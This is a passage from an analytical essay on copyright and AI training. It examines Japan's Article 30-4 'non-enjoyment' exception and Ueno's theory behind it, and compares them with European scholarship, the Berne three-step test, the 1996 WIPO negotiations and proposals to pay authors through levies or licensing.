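German courts have dealt with training more directly. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a Munich court held in November 2025, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, that the TDM exception generally covers mining for AI training. According to another firm, Hannes Snellman, simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word, and the court held that such memorisation went beyond mining. Japan's General Understanding puts more weight on the developer's intention, so a developer that did not intend its model to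 memorise lyrics would have a better defence in Japan than before the Munich court.

### Use "as a work" and the free enjoyment of works

The European ideas that resemble Ueno's go further than EU legislation. In his 2024 slides, Ueno distinguishes three ways to justify free data analysis. A legislature can cite its public benefits, as the EU directive does when it mentions innovation. It can balance copyright against another right, such as a right to research. Or it can say that copyright does not properly extend to data analysis, which is close to the reasoning behind Article 30-4.

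Ueno compares this last approach to trade mark law. A company infringes a trade mark by using it to tell buyers where goods come from. If it prints the same word without indicating the goods' origin, it has not used it as a trade mark. The European phrase "use as a work", which appears in the 2021 article's abstract, expresses similar reasoning for copyright.

In *Non-display uses of copyright works* (2011), Maurizio Borghi and Stavroula Karapapa discussed projects such as Google Books, which scanned books so that computers could process the text without displaying it to readers. They argued that such projects use works as data instead of as works, a use that copyright doctrine does not accommodate well. They also considered whether principles from data protection law might apply by analogy, so they did not assume that such uses should be free of all control.

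Rossana Ducato and Alain Strowel drew a firmer conclusion in 2019, in passages that Ueno's slides quote. They argued that infringement should require use as a work, and that mining is not such a use because it does not use a work's expressive features and "there is no public to enjoy the work". They thought the EU still needed this condition after adopting Article 4, because the condition would also exempt other copying, such as copying to check for plagiarism or to repair something that embodies a protected work. They noted that a US court had reached a similar result through fair use in the Google Books case.

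Ducato and Strowel's test usually gives the same result as Ueno's, but the two could differ on language models. A program that counts words ignores how an author writes, whereas a model trained on novels learns from their phrasing, so it is harder to say that training makes no use of the novels' expressive features. Ducato and Strowel could reply that the model keeps only general patterns, which copyright does not protect, but that reply is weaker when a model has memorised whole passages. Article 30-4 avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether anyone is meant to enjoy the expression, not on whether the developer uses it.

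German law has an older name, *freier Werkgenuss* (free enjoyment of a work), for the freedom to read a book or hear a song without the author's consent. *Lawfulness for Users in European Copyright Law* calls the freedom merely to use works a fundamental premise of copyright. Readers pay authors indirectly, because the publisher needs a licence to print the book and recovers the cost from readers.

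*Freier Werkgenuss* (free enjoyment of works) can be reconciled with Ueno's view that enjoyment is the reason to require permission, if licensing the publisher is a practical way to collect money from readers. Where there will be no readers, there is nobody to collect from. But someone could also use *freier Werkgenuss* to argue that a machine should be as free to read as a person. Ueno's argument depends on the fact that a person enjoys reading a novel and a program does not.

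European scholars cannot easily turn these theories into law. The EU reproduction right covers copying "by any means and in any form", which makes it hard to read in an unwritten condition that the copier use the work as a work. Ueno notes in the 2023 annex that EU countries may not be free to adopt TDM exceptions broader than the directive's. A change would therefore probably have to come from the EU legislature or the Court of Justice, and Szpunar's opinion does not support the Court making one.

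In the 2024 slides, Ueno leaves open the long-term question of whether enjoyment, the Japanese test, marks the boundary of what copyright should control, and whether that boundary might move as technology changes.

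## How other copyright scholars have used the article

Ueno's theory explains why a country might leave data analysis outside copyright, but the copyright treaties limit their members' freedom to do so. In 2022 Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, drew on Ueno's article to argue that the treaties allow members to leave text and data mining outside copyright. He first cites the article as a source on Japan's broad exemption. Later, in an argument about the meaning of "reproduction" in the treaties, he quotes Ueno's central claim that copyright does not need to cover a use that is not meant for anyone's enjoyment.

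Other scholars have written about Article 30-4 itself, but they can praise or criticise the rule without taking a view on Ueno's justification for it.

### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the oldest of the main copyright treaties, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction of their works "in any manner or form". Countries may make exceptions only if these pass the three-step test, which also appears in the World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement and in the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty. A WTO panel interpreted the TRIPS version in 2000, in a dispute over a US law that let bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. An exception has to meet all of these conditions:

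- It must be confined to "certain special cases". The panel took this to mean that the exception must be clearly defined and narrow, and it considered how many users could benefit.
- It must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work. The panel counted the markets that already earn owners significant money and those that could plausibly become important.
- It must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Every exception costs owners something, so the panel looked for an unreasonable loss of income.

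Article 30-4 is hard to reconcile with the requirement of a special case because it covers anyone, any type of work and any non-enjoyment purpose. Senftleben argues that research exceptions meet this requirement because only researchers benefit from them. Japan cannot make that argument for Article 30-4, which also lets companies train models for profit. Japan would have to argue that non-enjoyment is itself a clear and narrow enough category.

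Ueno's theory helps more with the other two conditions. If a use takes no income that copyright should protect, it is hard to see how it could conflict with normal exploitation or cause unreasonable prejudice. But the panel asked how much a market was worth or might come to be worth, whereas Ueno asks what kind of use people pay for. A court that followed the panel could therefore take the growing market for training licences into account.

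Senftleben wants to avoid this debate because he thinks copyright owners can use such vague conditions to deter legislatures from adopting exceptions that would pass the test. If copies made for mining are not "reproductions" in the treaty sense, international law does not require a country to have an exception for them, so the test does not apply.

### What the 1996 negotiators decided about temporary copies

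Senftleben's main evidence comes from the 1996 Geneva conference that produced the WIPO Copyright Treaty. A draft article of the treaty would have confirmed that the reproduction right covers copies "whether permanent or temporary". Computers make temporary copies constantly, for instance when they display a web page. The draft would have let countries exempt some of these copies, but only if the exemptions passed the three-step test.

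Many delegations objected. Singapore feared that researchers, libraries and private users would lose freedoms they already had. Denmark, Sweden and Norway argued that purely transient or incidental copies were not reproductions, and Switzerland, Australia and the African Group took similar positions. The conference dropped the article but adopted an agreed statement that storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction. The statement passed by 51 votes to 5, with 30 abstentions.

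From this Senftleben builds an analogy:

1. The Berne Convention does not define "reproduction", so an interpreter may consult the records of later negotiations to resolve the ambiguity.
2. The 1996 records show that countries kept the freedom to decide separately about each new category of copying.
3. Mining is a new category. The 1967 conference that adopted the reproduction right discussed photocopying and other copying for people to read.
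4. Countries have never agreed to bring mining under the right, so the treaties do not cover it.

Senftleben quotes Ueno's passage to support the claim that mining is a new category, alongside similar arguments by the US scholar Michael Carroll and by the European scholars who distinguish use "as a work" from use as data. Ueno, however, was arguing about what copyright needs to cover, and agreement among scholars on that question is weak evidence of what governments meant by a treaty term in 1967.

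The analogy is also weak because developers often store training sets for long periods, whereas the 1996 dispute was mostly about temporary copies. Senftleben concedes that mining often needs a stable collection of texts. He replies that the delegates did not have mining in mind when they adopted the statement on storage, and that the divided vote gives the statement little authority.

That weakens the evidence against Ueno but adds little in his favour. The Norwegian and African amendments would have excluded only temporary copies, and China's would have confirmed that the right covers permanent ones. Korea's comment is the closest the records come to Ueno's idea. Korea voted against the statement, arguing that copies with no economic relevance should not always count as reproductions.

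Senftleben also relies on a 1982 committee of government experts, which thought that storing a work in a computer was reproduction if the copy was stable enough "to permit their communication to an individual". He argues that mining copies fall outside this formula because nobody makes them for a person to read. But the formula concerns what a copy permits, not why someone made it, and a person could read a novel saved as a text file in a training set.

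The argument therefore works better for mining that keeps no lasting copies than for most AI training. Senftleben was writing about mining in research, not commercial chatbots. If he is right about the treaties, Japan was free to adopt its exception without passing the test, and the EU's stricter conditions were a choice. A Japanese developer would still need Article 30-4, because Japan's Copyright Act treats the saved file as a copy.

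Others insist that the test applies to AI training. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), a paper on attribution and language models, argues that any exception for AI input should comply with the test, and that neither the EU's TDM exceptions nor US fair use can justify copying that leads to products that compete significantly with the training material. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, calls the test a "ceiling" on national legislatures and objects to treating it as a non-problem. These objections concern the market for the finished product, which Senftleben's argument about the copies does not address.

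### Whether an EU country could adopt the rule

In *Text and data mining exceptions in the development of generative AI models*, Dermawan (2024) proposes that EU member states follow Japan in adopting a flexible exception for non-enjoyment purposes. Dermawan argues that such an exception could pass the three-step test, whereas Senftleben argues that the test is irrelevant.

Dermawan also argues that the German idea of *freier Werkgenuss* makes the Japanese rule familiar to Europeans, and invokes the slogan that "the right to read should be the right to mine". That slogan equates a mining program with a human reader, whereas Ueno's theory distinguishes between them.

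Dermawan's proposal also faces a legal obstacle. Ueno noted in 2023 that EU states may not be free to introduce TDM exceptions broader than those in the 2019 directive. Rosati (2025) explains in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* that the directive does let states adopt or keep broader exceptions if they are compatible with two older directives. The relevant provision in the main older directive covers teaching and scientific research, to the extent that a non-commercial purpose justifies the use. A member state might therefore give universities a broader exception, but it could not use that provision to let a company train a commercial model. The part of Dermawan's proposal that matters most to AI developers would need new EU legislation.

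Dermawan suggests much smaller changes for states that lack the political will for the main proposal. Their courts could favour a 72-hour response time where technical locks prevent mining, and could treat robots.txt as a warning that a website does not allow mining. Treating robots.txt this way would preserve a kind of opt-out, which Article 30-4 does not have.

National governments may not want to go even that far. 陳 (2026), an official at Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office, reports in *歐盟資料探勘限制規定於生成式 AI 訓練階段之適用性初探* that most EU member states still doubt whether the existing text and data mining exceptions cover AI training at all. Advocate General Szpunar has since advised the Court of Justice that they generally do.

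### Agreement on results, but not on reasons

In *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, Sag and Yu (2025) surveyed jurisdictions including the US, Israel, Japan, the UK, the EU, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates, and found more agreement than the European debate suggests. They describe an "emerging international equilibrium" in which countries allow AI training without the copyright owner's permission in some circumstances but not all.

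This agreement is loose, because it includes both the UK, which allows mining only for non-commercial research, and Japan, which allows it for profit. The survey is better evidence against a total ban than for Japan's version of the exception. One force Sag and Yu identify is a "race to the middle", in which countries reforming their laws avoid extreme positions, but Japan's rule is near the permissive end. Another is competition in AI, which gives a country a motive to permit training whether or not it accepts Ueno's theory.

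The remaining force, the distinction between expression and ideas, is closer to Ueno's argument. Sag and Yu argue that legal systems are converging on permission for "nonexpressive" uses, a concept they trace to reverse engineering and search engines. In a summary of the article, Sag also recommends work by Oren Bracha, who argues that nonexpressive training copies do not infringe, so a developer would not need a defence such as fair use. Bracha's argument resembles Ueno's claim that non-enjoyment uses lie outside copyright's inherent scope.

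Nonexpressive use and non-enjoyment are easy to confuse. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), which cites Japan as one of the most permissive systems, explains "enjoyment" as a loose translation of expressive use. But the two differ when, for example, a manufacturer copies a painting to test a printer. Engineers look closely at the painter's colours and lines to see whether the machine has reproduced them, so the test depends heavily on the painting's expression. Article 30-4 still permits the copying because the engineers are not looking at the painting for pleasure or instruction. In *AI Training and Copyright Infringement*, Hays (2024) says more accurately that the Japanese rule focuses on human experience, whereas Singapore and Europe have technical exceptions for data analysis.

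White's doctoral thesis at Bournemouth University, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), compares the law in the EU, Japan, the UK and the US in more detail. It examines, for example, whether users may share copies, how long they may store them, and whether a contract can override the exception. White spent five months at Waseda and thanks Ueno for guidance on Japanese copyright law. One of his supervisors, Maurizio Borghi, was an early proponent of the distinction between works and data, and the other, Dinusha Mendis, has written an article with Ueno. The thesis therefore comes from the same scholarly circle, and any agreement it shows with Ueno is not independent support.

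White, however, asks how copyright affects the adoption of machine learning and competition in AI markets, and he judges exceptions from the standpoint of economics and innovation policy. On that approach, evidence that a broad exception mainly helped the largest AI companies would count against the exception. It would not undermine Ueno's theory, which holds that copyright owners lose nothing they are entitled to, whoever benefits. White also proposes a new exception that would limit AI companies' own rights by giving people access to the software of AI models.

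### The case for licensing

Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law in Stockholm, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sag and Yu. In a 2025 study, she concludes that no existing exception or fair use defence fully covers unlicensed AI training, and that developers will have to buy licences. The international trade body for record companies requested the study, though Rosati says the views are her own. She does not cite Ueno and discusses Japan only briefly, but several of her arguments are relevant to Article 30-4.

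Rosati first argues that mining is only one part of AI training, so an exception for mining cannot cover the whole process. She criticises a Hamburg court that applied the EU's research exception to LAION, a non-profit that compiled a dataset of links to images. She says the court confused mining with training and never properly examined whether LAION was a research organisation. In 2025, a Hamburg appeal court also treated the creation of the dataset as mining, according to lecture slides by the German copyright scholar Peukert (2026).

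Whether or not this argument works in Europe, it has little force in Japan, because a training step that is not data analysis can still qualify under the catch-all provision in Article 30-4.

Rosati also argues that every exception requires a lawful source, even if the statute does not mention one, and she cites Japan's official guidance in support. That is hard to reconcile with Ueno's account, in which Japan has no such requirement.

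Third, she argues that training on protected works conflicts with their normal exploitation when the resulting model competes with them, as when a model trained on recordings produces new music. In support, she cites the Japanese government's example of a database that its owner already licenses for analysis. In Japan, that example applies to the database, not to the individual works in it, so it does not support a general duty to buy licences.

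She also cites the Japanese guidance as support for the view that a developer may not freely copy a musician's repertoire to train a model that writes in the musician's style. But the subcommittee's majority would agree only if the developer also meant to reproduce the musician's protected expression.

More fundamentally, Rosati and Ueno disagree about what copyright is for. Rosati calls exclusive rights "preventive", meaning that a user must have permission or a valid defence before acting, and she wants authors to keep control over how others use their works. Ueno starts from the owner's opportunity to be paid. Rosati's position explains better why an author may refuse a good offer, but it doesn't explain why that control should extend to copies nobody will read, which Ueno's theory addresses.

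Rosati also draws a different lesson from licensing deals than Sag and Yu do. She sees them as the way to make training lawful. Sag and Yu list them among the developments that could upset the equilibrium they describe, and Rosati quotes their warning that such deals may "weaken the position of AI developers" in fair use cases. The deals could have this effect because each one is evidence that a licensing market exists.

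### Paying authors while leaving training free

Senftleben's later work treats whether developers need permission and whether authors should be paid as separate questions, while Rosati answers them together. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, Senftleben (2023) worries that machines will replace human authors in journalism, writing, music and the visual arts. He considers building a payment system on the EU opt-out, which would let owners withhold their works until developers paid. Because this would be legally and practically difficult, he prefers a levy on all providers of generative AI. Collecting societies, which manage rights for many authors, would handle the money, and some of it could go to social and cultural funds. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) again combines removing copyright obstacles to training with paying authors.

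Senftleben's levy is compatible with much of what Ueno says. A developer could still copy novels for training without permission, and the levy would address the income authors lose when readers turn to AI-written books. It would also help novelists whose style a model imitates. But a payment that does not depend on the use of a particular work looks more like a tax to support culture than a price for using copyright material. Senftleben would have to explain why AI companies owe it when human imitators do not. The obvious answer is the scale on which AI replaces authors' work, but scale is not a relevant factor in Ueno's theory.

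Moerland (2024), in *Text- and data mining beyond borders*, takes a position further from Ueno's. She wants human creators to be paid, either through a requirement of lawful access or through a levy or statutory licence that applies when developers use their works as training data. A statutory licence would allow this use but require developers to pay for it, while Ueno thinks no payment is needed. A lawful access requirement would cost developers less, perhaps only the price of one copy. Moerland also warns against rules that drive training out of a region, because she wants the dominant models to learn from the values and cultural heritage of every part of the world.

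Translators make the most direct challenge to the enjoyment criterion. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) calls what Article 30-4 allows "appropriation without consumption". Its main example is the translation memory, a file that pairs sentences with their translations so that translators can reuse them. Nobody reads such a file for enjoyment, and the paper accepts that training on one is generally lawful in Japan. Yet the file is valuable because it shows how a skilled person solved thousands of small wording problems, and a system trained on it may take over the translator's next job. Ueno could answer that copyright protects the translated sentences and not the skill behind them. That is legally sound, but it does little to help a translator whose income never depended on readers enjoying the file.

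A levy could also fail the three-step test. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* points out that if AI output conflicts with the normal exploitation of works, the test forbids exceptions for training altogether. Paying authors would not save the exceptions, because payment can make prejudice to owners reasonable but cannot remove a conflict with normal exploitation. Senftleben's 2022 argument, if it is right, would let legislatures combine free training with payment to authors.

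In Japan, a manga artist who became a lawmaker has suggested that AI companies set aside a share of their revenue for artists whose works they trained on, according to Hays. The ruling party's 2024 white paper on AI, whose title called for "the most AI-friendly country", only promoted recommendations that encourage AI companies and copyright owners to agree on payment by contract.
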